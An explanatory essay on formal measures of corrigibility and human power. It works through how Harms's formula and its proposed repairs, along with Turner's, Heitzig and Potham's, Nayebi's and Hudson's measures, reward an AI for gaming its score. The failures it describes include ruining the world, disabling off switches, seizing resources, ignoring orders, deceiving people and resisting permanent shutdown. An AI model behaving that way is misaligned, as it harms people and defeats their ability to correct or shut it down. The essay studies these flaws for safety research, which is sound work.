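Harms gives no numbers for this argument, so the figures below are not his. They extend the earlier shutdown example by adding a ruined world, which everybody rates at −100. The people in Q are still split evenly between wanting a shutdown, paperclips and staples, and they rate their favourite at 100 and the other two at 0. For now, everybody orders exactly what they want.

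The table covers the case where the values used to judge the outcome belong to a person who wants paperclips. The order in the first term is therefore always for paperclips, while the order in the baseline is for whatever the stand-in wants.

| What the stand-in wants | Obedient AI: first term | Obedient AI: baseline | Ruinous AI: first term | Ruinous AI: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 100 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
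| Staples | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Shutdown | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Average | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | −100 |

Subtracting the baseline gives 66.7 for the obedient AI and 133.3 for the ruinous one. The results are the same for a person who wants staples or a shutdown, so these figures are also the principal's power averaged over Q. No policy can beat 133.3 here, because a third of the pairs of values match and contribute nothing, and for the rest the two ratings can differ by at most 200.

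The rest of the corrigibility score doesn't change the ranking. Under the null policy the principal has no power, so empowerment equals power. The AI ruins the world only after the principal has given the order, so it hasn't changed the values behind that order, and the similarity factor stays at 1. The full scores are therefore also 66.7 and 133.3.

The AI's behaviour before the order would give little warning of the ruin. If people get one order in ten wrong, as in the earlier example, obedience scores 56.7 and ruin scores 113.3. The ruinous AI can get back to 133.3 by helping the principal express themselves clearly, so it has the same reason as an obedient AI to protect their values and improve their means of giving orders. The principal is better off if it fails to prevent a mistake, because someone who wants a shutdown but accidentally asks for staples gets staples, while someone who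 correctly asks for a shutdown gets the ruined world.

A weaker AI would do less damage, but for the same reason. If the worst it can manage is a slightly spoiled world that everybody rates at −10, spoiling the world when values and order agree still scores 73.3, more than obeying does.

The AI needs some way to learn the principal's values other than from their order. Suppose it reads them from the principal's face and, when it misreads, is equally likely to pick either of the other two wishes. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Obeying scores 66.7 however well the AI reads faces. Ruining the world whenever the face seems to match the order scores 133.3 times the AI's accuracy, which is higher once accuracy exceeds 50%. Developers who tested the AI at 45% accuracy would see it obey every order, but at 55% it would score higher by ruining the world.

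The AI has to learn the principal's values from something those values affect at the time, such as body language or brain activity. Memories of what the principal usually likes wouldn't be enough, because they belong to the environment, which the formula keeps fixed when it swaps in the stand-in's values.

### Why seeing the values mattered

In 2024 Harms had thought it made no difference whether the AI could see the principal's values. He reasoned that the real values affect the score only through the similarity factor.

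The premise is correct, since a policy that gave a power of 66.7 would still give 66.7 if somebody with different tastes replaced the principal. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the score depends on how the AI would respond to every combination of values and action, including combinations that will never occur. The formula draws outcomes from P(D | x, v′, a), which depends on what the AI does. In the four-node graph, the arrow from values to the domain represents this response, just as it represents servants reading Queen Alice's face.

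Sampling the stand-in's values gives sensible results for servants who look only at Alice's face and for servants who look only at her order. Harms didn't consider servants who look at both and compare the two. In the three-wish example, this comparison raises the principal's measured power from 66.7 to 133.3, but the principal, whose values and order match, gets the worst available outcome.

### Outcomes that other people hate

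An AI that sees only orders can't use this trick, but it may still do great harm by giving one person a world that everybody else hates, a possibility Harms wondered about in 2024.

The score can be rearranged so that, for an AI that responds only to orders, the credit for each order is how the person who gave it rates the result, minus the average rating among the people in Q. A person who asks for paperclips and gets them rates the result at 100. Two-thirds of people rate it at 0, so the average is 33.3 and the score for obedience is 66.7.

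Now suppose there is another available outcome for each of the three wishes, which people with that wish rate at 90 and everybody else rates at −100. When somebody asks for paperclips, for example, the AI could make slightly fewer and spend the saved effort wrecking every staple factory and making sure nobody can ever shut it down. When somebody asks for a shutdown, it could wreck both kinds of factory and then shut down a little late.

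The average rating of such an outcome is (90 − 100 − 100) / 3, or −36.7. The AI therefore gets a credit of 90 + 36.7, or 126.7, nearly twice what it gets for doing as the principal asked. An AI that always delivered these outcomes wouldn't need to know anything about the principal except what they had ordered.

An AI ordered to make paperclips disables its own off switch because people who want a shutdown would hate that. This is a failure of corrigibility even though the real principal gets most of what they asked for, because they may be content today and want a shutdown next week.

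An outcome can beat obedience even if the people who gave the order barely like it. In this example, that happens whenever their rating plus the size of the others' negative rating exceeds 100. If the person who asked for paperclips rates an outcome 1 and the others rate it −100, it scores 67.3, compared with 66.7 for plain paperclips. The AI would therefore take away almost everything the principal wanted to bring about an outcome that is bad for people who exist only in Q.

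Harms's 2024 calculation for the ideal case could not settle whether an AI would behave like this, because it assumed the point in question, that the AI would bring about the best outcome according to the values revealed in the order.

The two kinds of misbehaviour can also be combined, by an AI that sees both values and orders.

| Policy | Must the AI see values? | Principal's power | What a real principal gets |
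|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry out the order | No | 66.7 | 100 |
| Always deliver the version that others hate | No | 126.7 | 90 |
| Carry out the order if it conflicts with the values; otherwise ruin the world | Yes | 133.3 | −100 |
| Carry out the order if it conflicts with the values; otherwise deliver the version that others hate | Yes | 133.3 | 90 |

The last two policies tie, even though the real principal rates one result at −100 and the other at 90. When values and order agree, the opinion of the person who gave the order enters both terms and cancels, leaving only everybody else's opinions. If the others rated the hated outcomes at −99 instead of −100, the last policy would score 132.7 and the AI would choose to ruin the world, making its principal worse off by 190 to raise the score by less than one point.

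### What the people in Q have in common

Both kinds of harm require outcomes that the people in Q dislike on average. Harms assumes that typical values share such dislikes, but that depends on what is in Q, and his own worked example has no shared dislikes.

In the dinner example, every rating from −100 to 100 is equally likely, so the average rating of every food is 0. Whether Queen Alice's servants bring the stand-in pizza, cake or broccoli, the baseline term, averaged over everyone in Q, is still 0. They can raise her power only by raising the first term, which means obeying her. Testing every possible kind of servant on this example, including servants who compare her face with her order, would not have revealed the flaw.

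The same is true of any Q that gives each set of values and its exact opposite equal weight. For example, such a Q gives equal weight to wanting as many staples as possible and wanting as few as possible. These opposite valuations cancel, so no world is bad on average and the baseline term is always zero. The formula then behaves as if that term had been removed, which is one of the repairs Harms later considered.

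A Q weighted by simplicity might come close to this balance, since descriptions of some values and of their opposite differ very little in length, but coming close isn't enough. Suppose that asking for less of something takes one more binary digit to describe than asking for more of it, and that each extra digit halves the weight. People who want more then have two-thirds of the weight. If they all rate a world at −100 and their opposites rate it at 100, its average is −33.3. The AI would still gain by creating that world whenever values and order agree.

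The imbalance can be much smaller than that. When the principal's values and order agree, only the weight of those values favours obedience in the sum, and that weight is tiny if Q covers millions of sets of values. Any shared dislike that outweighs it will tip the AI towards harm.

What the AI would do to the world also depends on Q. If most people in Q want more of something, the worst outcome for them might be a world with almost nothing in it. The AI would favour torture only if many people in Q cared about suffering. A more realistic Q would therefore make the outcome worse under the original formula. People disagree about a great deal, but most would hate a world full of torture, so an AI that scored itself by a Q fitted to human goals would have a clear reason to create one.

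### How the flaw went unnoticed

In his defence, Harms said that none of the other researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the problem either. But he conceded that few people had scrutinised the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had checked it seriously.

Harms warned readers from the start that he probably couldn't see everything wrong with the formula. Most of the flaws he listed at the time were things the formula leaves out or treats too strictly. Only his remark about making worlds terrible by other people's values pointed towards the real danger. In November 2025 he said the most important lesson was not to trust his mathematics.

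Harms had also mostly tested his definition by describing some servants, calculating Alice's power, and checking whether the number matched his intuition. This is a good way to find out whether a definition is sensible, and it exposed the fault in his earlier version. But an AI that maximises a score looks for whichever behaviour scores highest, and nobody would think of most of the candidates by imagining servants.

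A computer can do that search for a small enough problem. The example with three wishes has nine combinations of values and order, and four possible outcomes for each, so the AI has 4⁹, or 262,144, possible rules to follow. A short program could score all of them in seconds, and the highest-scoring rule would be the one that ruins the world whenever people ask for what they want. The search would have revealed this problem only in an example that included a disliked outcome, and the dinner menu had none.

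One reader suggested that Harms turn the episode into an exercise by presenting the idea, explaining why it had seemed promising, giving the formula, and telling readers to find out how it was dangerously broken before reading on. The reader thought more people should do this with their broken ideas, because practice at attacking ambitious theories is rare.

Harms's rule of thumb from this was to be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to represent a person's values, even hypothetical ones. Skade thought that being scared of minus signs was a good lesson. Harms added that the episode was very weak evidence for the danger of sign errors, which make an AI pursue the opposite of what its makers intended and could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. That assessment seems right, since nobody had trained an AI on the formula. Harms had also included the minus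 sign deliberately, for a reason that still makes sense in a definition of powerlessness. It became dangerous only when he asked what an AI would do to make the result as large as possible.

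## Proposed repairs and what each one breaks

In *Serious Flaws in CAST* (2025), Harms disclosed the flaw and considered two ways to repair the formula. A reviewer of his essays later suggested two more. All four change the baseline term. Harms and the reviewer give no worked examples, so the figures below are not theirs.

The world with three wishes is a test case for every repair. Each person again rates their own wish at 100, the other two at 0 and a ruined world at −100, and orders exactly what they want. In the formulas, *f* is still the AI's rule for turning values and an order into an outcome, and *v*, *v′* and *v\** are independent samples from Q.

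| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Original | E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))] |
| No baseline (Harms's power′) | E[v(f(v′, v))] |
| Third sample (Harms's power\*) | E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v\*, v′))] |
| Half baseline (the reviewer's) | E[v(f(v′, v))] − ½ × E[v(f(v′, v′))] |

The next table gives each version's score for five policies. Two of the policies use the outcomes from the previous section that the person giving the order rates at 90 and everybody else rates at −100.

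| What the AI does | Original | No baseline | Third sample | Half baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carries out the order | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Ruins the world if values and order match, otherwise obeys | 133.3 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 83.3 |
| Always delivers the version others hate | 126.7 | 90 | 126.7 | 108.3 |
| Delivers the version others hate if values and order match, otherwise obeys | 133.3 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 115 |
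| Makes paperclips whatever the order | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 16.7 |

Obedience comes out on top only in the version with no baseline.

### Dropping the baseline term

Harms called this the obvious patch. In full, it is

power′(x) = E[v(d)], with v ~ Q, v′ ~ Q, a ~ P(A | x, v), d ~ P(D | x, v′, a)

If the AI ruins the world when values and order match, it now loses 200 points in a third of the cases and gains nothing in the others, so its score falls from 100 to 33.3. Other people's opinions no longer affect the credit for an order, so the AI also loses points by delivering the version those people hate. The AI still sees the stand-in's values while it hears the principal's order, so it gets little credit for reading the principal's face. If it read the face and ignored orders, it would score 33.3, the same as if it always made paperclips.

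But a principal whose orders change nothing should have zero power, and Harms included the baseline term to ensure that. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies an AI that influences a person only by advising them, similarly requires the AI's measured power to be exactly zero when its messages have no effect.

The missing zero causes trouble when the AI can't hear orders clearly. Suppose the principal speaks over a bad phone line, and the AI hears the right wish half the time and each of the two wrong ones a quarter of the time. If it does whatever it hears, the principal gets 50 on average. Suppose it could instead play music, which everybody rates at 60.

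| Formula | Do whatever it hears | Play music |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 50 | 60 |
| Original, for an AI that can't see values | 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 | 60 − 60 = 0 |

Without the baseline, the AI plays music and ignores the phone, even if it hears an order to shut down. Under the original formula, the music adds nothing to the score, because people would enjoy it whatever they had ordered.

The AI ignores every shutdown order it hears, even though half of them are real. One could defend this because the principal gets 60 instead of 50. But the AI relies on its own estimate of how unreliable the line is, so if it underestimates how clearly its principal speaks, it will ignore clear orders.

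Harms himself raises a similar objection, that the AI falls back on the values Q favours when the principal's wishes are unclear. If the AI could serve most of those values better by gaining power, it might gather power until the principal makes their wishes clear. Suppose the principal has said nothing yet, and all three kinds of people are equally likely to stay silent. The AI could seize every steelworks. People who want paperclips or staples rate this at 70, and people who want a shutdown rate it at −20, for an average of 40. Granting one of the three wishes at random averages only 33.3, so the AI seizes the steelworks. If the principal then orders a shutdown, the AI obeys, but it has already taken the steelworks.

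Harms pointed out that the AI would still have a reason to give the principal a clear way to express their preferences. Repairing the phone line would raise its score from 60 to 100, and the AI would then obey. So the problem arises mainly when the AI can't easily resolve its doubts. Skade's learned prior wouldn't remove the problem, because real people like music too, so the AI would still play it and ignore the phone.

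Dropping the baseline also invalidates Harms's answer to Skade about forced orders, which relied on the two terms cancelling. On the bad phone line, an AI that pressured everybody into asking for music would score 60, more than it would by listening. On a clear line it has little reason to do this, since obeying scores 100 and forcing everybody to order paperclips scores 33.3.

The full score still includes another subtraction, because empowerment subtracts the principal's power under the null policy. If the null policy means that the AI never acts at all, the AI can't change that term. But Harms had suggested comparing the AI with a version of itself that freezes for one minute, and the AI can influence what such a freeze would do. It could set a trap so that any freeze leads to ruin. If everybody would rate the result of an ordinary freeze at 0 and ruin at −100, an obedient AI has an empowerment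 of 100 − 0 = 100 without the trap and 100 − (−100) = 200 with it. The original formula would not have rewarded this, because a principal has zero power in a world that is ruined whatever they do. Harms doesn't discuss this combination. The AI would have to set the trap before the minute in question, so focusing it on the present might weaken its motive.

### How little the ordinary case counts

A real principal's order nearly always matches their values. The formula without a baseline samples the two independently, so with *n* equally likely wishes they match only one time in *n*. Ruining the world when they match therefore lowers the score by 200/*n*, which is 66.7 points with three wishes, 0.2 with a thousand, and 0.0002 with a million.

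An AI that maximised the score exactly would still obey, since it would avoid even a tiny loss. But developers can only approximate the score. Suppose Q contains a million equally likely sets of values and the developers estimate the score from 10,000 random pairs. There is a 99% chance that no pair matches, in which case training never covers a principal who wants what they asked for. The AI would probably obey such a principal anyway, since it has learnt to obey everybody else and isn't rewarded for making an exception. But if it didn't, tests that used the same kind of sample would probably miss the failure.

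The developers could include more matching pairs. When orders are clear, obedience would remain the best policy whatever the share of matching pairs. But Harms sampled the stand-in's values separately so that the AI couldn't raise its score by reading faces, and matching pairs make faces informative again. If half of the pairs matched and the rest were sampled at random, the AI could read the right wish from the face two-thirds of the time. On the bad phone line, where the order is right only half the time, the AI would do better to follow the face than the order.

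### Sampling a third set of values

Harms's other repair keeps the baseline but changes whose values the AI sees in it:

power\*(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

The outcome *d* comes about as before. For *d′*, the order comes from the stand-in and the AI sees the values of a third person:

v\* ~ Q, a′ ~ P(A | x, v′), d′ ~ P(D | x, v\*, a′)

Values and order now match equally often in both terms, so the AI can no longer infer from a match that it is in the baseline. If it ruins the world whenever they match, the first term falls from 100 to 33.3 and the baseline falls from 33.3 to −11.1, so power drops from 66.7 to 44.4.

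Harms believed this version stops the AI from getting anything useful out of the principal's values, and the algebra supports him. In the three-wish world, whatever values the AI sees, it gets the same credit for an outcome as the original formula gives an AI that can only hear orders. Ruining the world scores −100 − (−100) = 0, and plain obedience scores 100 − 33.3 = 66.7.

That credit includes the reward for outcomes that other people hate, and an AI that always delivers them still scores 126.7. The repair fixes the flaw Harms found in 2025 but not the one he wondered about in 2024.

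This version also gives the AI no guidance when the principal's action is uninformative. If everyone is equally likely to stay silent, the average rating of any outcome among silent people equals the average among all people, so every outcome scores 0. While the principal is silent, the AI has no preference between waiting and ruining the world. Dropping the baseline would give it a strong reason not to ruin the world, but also a reason to seize the steelworks.

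Harms described this repair as an attempt to cut the causal arrow from the principal's values to the AI's action, but added in a footnote that nobody can really cut it. The AI acts in the actual world, where it may well be able to tell what people want. If its developers choose its policy using a model in which it can't tell, they have no way of knowing what it will do if it can. For example, they might train it on written orders alone and then deploy it with cameras. Harms concluded that they would have to teach the AI to ignore the principal's values, because they can't safely assume it won't notice them. The third sample does at least remove the reward for using those values.

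Harms also complained that this version is more complicated than the original and keeps the minus sign, and he didn't think it cleanly captured what power means.

### Shrinking the baseline

The reviewer expected a plausible fix to exist and wanted somebody to test the candidates. One suggestion was to subtract only half of the baseline. The reviewer's notation is brief, but its natural reading is the half-baseline formula in the first table.

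In the three-wish world, obeying and ruining the world then tie at 83.3. Adding more wishes breaks the tie in favour of ruin.

| Number of equally likely wishes | Obeying | Ruining the world if values and order match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 99.95 | 149.8 |

Ruin lowers the first term of the AI's score by 200/n, which shrinks as the number of wishes grows. The gain from a lower baseline doesn't shrink, because in the baseline the AI ruins the world every time, however many wishes there are.

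Subtracting a smaller fraction of the baseline stops working as the number of wishes grows. With *n* wishes, ruin scores higher than obedience whenever the fraction is more than 2/(n + 1), so with a thousand wishes even 1% is too much. The reviewer thought that halving the baseline would prevent the AI from ruining the universe, but this is true only with fewer than three wishes, or with exactly three if the tie is broken in favor of obedience. With three wishes, the AI could also score 115 by delivering the version others hate whenever values and order match.

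The reviewer acknowledged that the halved version doesn't prevent the AI from accumulating resources and giving them to the user. The other versions don't either, because they all share the same first term, and an AI that owns more steel can do more for somebody who wants paperclips.

### Putting a floor under the baseline

The reviewer also suggested subtracting whichever is larger, the usual baseline or how well things go with "no actions". This sounds promising because the AI would gain nothing by making the baseline worse than inaction. But the reviewer doesn't say whether the AI or the principal is inactive, or whether to compare the two quantities as averages or separately for each person.

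The answers matter. For the readings in which the AI is idle, suppose that everybody rates the result at 0.

| Reading of the "max" formula | Obeys | Ruins the world if values and order match | Always delivers the version others hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is idle; compare averages | 66.7 | 33.3 | 90 |
| The AI is idle; compare for each person | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60 |
| The principal is silent | 66.7 | 133.3 | 126.7 |

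The last reading fails because the AI decides what happens when the principal is silent. It can plan to ruin the world in that case too, which lowers the floor to −100. The AI loses nothing by planning this, since nobody in the example ever stays silent.

The middle reading works in this table only because people rate an idle AI as highly as one that grants somebody else's wish. If they all rated an idle AI at −50, obeying would still score 66.7, but ruining the world would score 33.3 + 50 = 83.3. With three wishes, ruining the world scores higher than obeying whenever people rate an idle AI below −33.3, and with a thousand wishes the threshold is −0.1. People might easily rate a capable AI that low for being idle, since they could prefer that it do something useful for somebody rather than nothing.

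### Giving up on the formula

Harms decided the right response was to "halt, melt, and catch fire", so he discarded the formalism and kept it only as a cautionary tale. He and Skade do not appear to have published a corrected version. Other researchers have proposed goals for AI based on human power, such as the one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), but these are separate measures, not repairs of Harms's.

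Harms still supports work on formalising corrigibility. In 2026 he became manager of a new Corrigibility Research Fund, which received more than 100 applications in its first round. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he lists mathematical formalisation among the promising approaches that almost nobody proposed. He thinks it has a limited role in building AI with current methods but is extremely valuable for testing intuitions.

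*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* describes one such project among its eight grants, a $20,000 award to Xuanyi Wang, a recent philosophy graduate who has worked on language models in industry, and Shuo Li Liu, a Princeton economist who specialises in decision theory. They plan to spend eight weeks trying to define corrigibility in measurable terms. Their evidence of what the principal wants will include written instructions given to AI systems and transcripts of people correcting those systems. They also want to prove that a corrigible AI would accept shutdown, and to check their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Harms called their revised proposal very promising, but he was "unsure that they can make headway on a formalism".

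## Other measures of human power, put to the same tests

Some researchers scored power by averaging over goals that someone might have before Harms did, and others have formalised corrigibility without measuring power. This section compares their work with his on three points: whether the measure subtracts anything that depends on people's values, as the baseline term did; whether an AI earns credit for obeying people or for satisfying them by any route; and whether it can change what they want without losing points. None of these researchers ran Harms's counterexamples on their own proposals, so the answers below, and all figures for the three-wish world and Queen Alice, do not come from them.

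### Turner's three measures

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and several co-authors developed a measure called POWER to show that most goals give an AI a reason to keep its options open. The POWER of a situation is the value someone could get from then on by acting perfectly, averaged over a fixed distribution of goals. If that person is the principal, POWER in the three-wish world is 100 when the AI carries out every order and −100 when it ruins the world whatever people say. POWER has no baseline that would reward the AI for making things worse.

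POWER therefore behaves much like Harms's formula without its baseline. If the AI plays music that everybody rates at 60 and ignores all orders, POWER is 60, although nobody's choice matters. Reading people's faces does not raise the score, because in Turner's model the world responds only to actions. POWER also does not account for human error, so a confusing control panel scores as well as a clear one. And since the distribution of goals is fixed, brainwashing people does not lower the score.

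Turner's second idea, non-obstruction, is a condition rather than a score. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if a person with any goal in the set does at least as well with the AI on as with it off. Turner offered this as a reason to want corrigibility, since for a wide range of goals, an AI that people can correct is unlikely to leave them worse off.

Non-obstruction's comparison with "off" does depend on people's values, but an AI that has never run can't have made the "off" outcome worse. An AI that ruins the world fails the test whatever people want. But non-obstruction doesn't require obedience. An AI that makes paperclips whatever anyone says still passes if nothing would have been made without it, because the people who wanted staples are no worse off.

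Non-obstruction handles changes of values better than the similarity factor does. The similarity factor missed an AI that reversed Alice's tastes when she was equally likely to prefer pizza or broccoli. Non-obstruction checks each goal separately. If Alice originally wanted pizza, she now orders broccoli and does worse by her original goal, so the AI fails the test. The AI would also fail if honest philosophy lessons had led her to the same change.

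Turner's third measure concerns corrigibility directly. It asks how much a person's behaviour can determine the policy that the AI will follow at some later time *n*:

corrigibility = max I(human's policy ; AI's policy at time n)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the person's behaviour might vary. If the person can reliably steer the AI into any of eight policies, the result is 3 bits. If the AI ignores them, the result is 0, and no subtraction is needed to get this because the measure doesn't include human values.

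But information doesn't measure whether people get what they ask for. In the three-wish world, an obedient AI scores about 1.58 bits. An AI that always makes staples when asked for paperclips and vice versa gets the same score, as does one that responds to each of the three orders by ruining the world in a different way.

### Why a fixed ranking of outcomes fails

Turner also argued that one way of formalising corrigibility is incoherent for an AI that maximises expected utility. His example has three places, A, B and C, and an AI whose utility depends only on where it is after ten steps. On the first step, the AI can disable correction and then go to any of the three. Otherwise, a person corrects it and sends it to a place they choose. Turner calls the AI strictly corrigible to that correction if disabling is never among its best options.

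Suppose the person would send the AI to A. If the AI cares only about where it ends up, it can't be strictly corrigible, because it could disable correction and still go to A. If it also cares whether somebody corrected it, there are four possible outcomes, A after a correction and A, B or C without one. Turner showed that, for any given set of ratings, allowing the correction is strictly best under at most a quarter of the ways of assigning those ratings to the outcomes.

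People want an AI that accepts whichever correction they choose. If the AI must strictly prefer accepting correction to disabling it, it has to rate every corrected outcome above every uncorrected one. This works until the AI enters a world where people would leave it alone by default, which gives it a reason to manipulate them into correcting it. If disabling correction only has to be no better than accepting it, the AI can accept every correction only by rating every outcome the same, which leaves it with no goal.

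Soares and his co-authors found that a low shutdown reward makes the AI prevent the button press and a high one makes the AI cause it. Turner's version of this problem applies to any fixed ranking of final outcomes. Harms's score isn't a fixed ranking, because it depends on what the AI would have done if given other orders, so Turner's argument doesn't rule it out.

Turner noticed a partial escape of the same kind in attainable utility preservation, a method he had worked on earlier. This method penalises an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. If people would shut the AI down after it did nothing, avoiding shutdown is a large change, so the penalty discourages it. This works only in a narrow range of situations, and Turner did not regard it as a solution.

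### Heitzig and Potham's long-term human power

The closest relative of Harms's measure comes from Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, who also wrote the 2025 paper on corrigibility with Harms. As Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, their robot never tries to learn what a person actually wants. It considers many possible goals, each of which is simply a set of situations that the person would count as success. A person's power in situation *s* is

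W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

V(s, g) is the probability that a person with goal *g* attains it, given how the robot behaves and how well people choose. A person who can attain any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta), which is 2 in the paper, rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 0 bits.

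To combine people, the robot takes X, the sum inside the logarithm, for each person, adds up 1/X, raises the total to the power 1.1 and makes the result negative. The reward therefore rises as people gain power, because 1/X shrinks. Using 1/X protects the people with the least power. Two people with two options each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the robot from giving people a lot of power at one time and little at another. The robot then adds up its expected reward over time, counting later rewards slightly less.

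It also chooses better actions more often rather than maximising strictly, in case the measure has missed something about power that strict maximisation would destroy. The paper acknowledges that a robot that sometimes takes worse actions has some chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

The next table compares this measure with Harms's in the three-wish world, counting only the current order. Heitzig and Potham require every situation to satisfy some possible goal, so a ruined world counts as a fourth goal, though nobody can order it.

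| What the AI does | Harms's original power | Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the order | 66.7 | 1.58 |
| Ignores the order and grants the wish it reads in the person's face | 0 | 1.58 |
| Makes paperclips whatever the order | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers the version that other people hate | 126.7 | 1.58 |
| Ruins the world if the order matches the values it reads in the person's face, otherwise obeys | 133.3 | 0 at most |

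Harms's formula gives the last policy 133.3 because ruining the world always lowers the baseline term, but lowers the first term only when the stand-in happens to share the principal's wish. Heitzig and Potham's measure has no baseline and no stand-in, so it passes the ruin test. It uses the same goal to produce the order and to judge the result, so the two always match, and an AI that ruins the world when they match does so for all three wishes. The AI also gains nothing from outcomes that others hate. If such an outcome includes a disabled off switch, the AI loses reward later because people have fewer options.

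The second row shows where the measure differs most from Harms's. V(s, g) counts success however it happens, so if the model treats facial expressions as something the robot can respond to, servants who read Alice's face and ignore her orders score as well as perfectly obedient ones would. They score 1.58 bits, compared with 1.28 for servants who follow the orders she actually gives, because she misspeaks 10% of the time.

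The robot still has a reason to make its behaviour predictable. Heitzig and Potham have it assume that people expect the worst behaviour it hasn't ruled out. In their example, it can perform task A or task B immediately, or first promise that one button means A and the other means B. If it lets the person press a button without making that promise, the person can only guess which button means which task. The promise is worth 1 bit if people always press the right button, and acting without asking is worth 0 bits.

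With ζ at 2, however, if people press the right button less than about 71% of the time, the promise is worth less than acting without asking, so the robot picks a task itself. Dropping the baseline from Harms's formula led to the same behaviour on the bad phone line, where the AI played music.

The measure does not protect the goals people already have. The robot treats all possible goals alike, so it can talk someone out of one and into another without penalty. It can even gain by deceiving people about each other. In one of the paper's examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, the defector is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If both defect, each has a one-in-six chance. A person who expects the other to defect does best by cooperating, so the robot falsely convinces each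 of them that the other will defect. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the deception, but they also propose a penalty for giving people wrong beliefs about one another.

How the robot treats shutdown depends on how useful it estimates itself to be. If it can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually enable the pause button, since people gain an option and can restart it. It will usually disable the destroy button, because destroying it would deprive people of its help forever. In one calculation, people have a power (X) of 100 with the robot running, and the chance that they destroy it is 0.1% in each period. The robot leaves the destroy button working only if people's power without the robot would be at least about 92. It therefore breaks the requirement that it have no incentive to prevent a permanent shutdown. The average version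 of Harms's score gave an AI the same reason to refuse one.

The robot treats other irreversible orders more gently. With a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation twice before obeying. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the 2026 follow-up, uses a slightly different formula that also counts the delay from giving the order, and there the robot asks only once.

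The 2025 experiment tested something much simpler. In a small grid, a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot knew only that the person might want to reach any open square. It was trained to increase the person's power, using a previously trained model of how the person would pursue each goal. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help from the measure alone in a tiny world with a single person. The results about buttons, promises and deception come from calculations, and the 2026 paper adds theory but no experiments.

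That paper replaces many of the original design choices with axioms, such as the rule that adding an unreachable goal should not change a person's power. It also suggests a middle way between empowering people and assisting them, in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. This is close to Skade's learned prior, and as with that prior, a robot that never stops learning has a reason to make people easy to please.

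### Nayebi's ranked terms

Two other designs avoid these questions by not sampling human values. The first, which Nayebi (2025) presents in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores an assistant on five separate terms in order of importance:

1. waiting for human approval, which earns +1, while acting without it or shutting itself down earns −1
2. leaving the off switch as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing
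3. telling the truth
4. making little difference to a range of other measures, a version of attainable utility preservation
5. doing its ordinary task well

Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds the terms with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety term. If the task term lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest fourth-term penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 would work. He proves that in a one-round game, where the assistant can act, wait or shut down, its best policy is always to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and then do its task as well as it can. Much of this is built into the scoring, since the first term rewards the assistant for waiting.

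The more useful result covers an assistant that has learned the terms imperfectly. Its chance of breaking a safety rule is at most a constant times its combined error. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so if the combined error is 0.01, the chance is at most 3.2%. To prove that people also benefit, Nayebi assumes that they switch the assistant off whenever that is better, and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

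Nayebi extends the proof to many rounds and to assistants that create copies of themselves. The extended proof requires the margins between the weights to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is how much the assistant values the next round relative to this one. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. This limit, which Nayebi doesn't derive, means that the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that plans even a few rounds ahead.

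The design passes the ruin test in the sense that it never rewards the assistant for making an imagined person worse off. It rewards obedience over satisfaction, because the assistant waits for approval even when it is sure of the answer. It has no term that protects people's values, although truthfulness rules out lying to change them.

Nayebi's framework has a different problem because it compares the assistant's actions with doing nothing. The second term penalises any change in whether the off switch works, including an improvement, so an assistant that finds the switch broken loses points by repairing it. Soares and his co-authors wanted such repairs to be encouraged. In the version Nayebi published in February 2026, the fourth term also measures whether the assistant's own five terms have stayed the same, so the assistant would lose points if it pointed out a fault in them and people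 then corrected it. Nayebi writes in that version that the framework is not a "turn-key solution" for current language models.

### Hudson's transformed goals

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from any goal a developer chooses and changes it so that the AI has no incentive to avoid updates or shutdown. Each action comes with a free choice to accept or reject any update. The AI's reward for an action is the total reward expected under the original goal if it took that action and rejected updates. It receives this reward immediately and gives no weight to later rewards. It also gets a small bonus for accepting updates.

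Suppose a task is worth 100, unplugging the off switch first subtracts 10, the bonus is 1, and a person is about to tell the AI to stop.

| What the AI does | Updates | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | Rejects | 100 | 100 |
| Unplugs the switch, then does the task | Rejects | 90 | 90 |
| Unplugs the switch, then does the task | Accepts | 90 | 91 |
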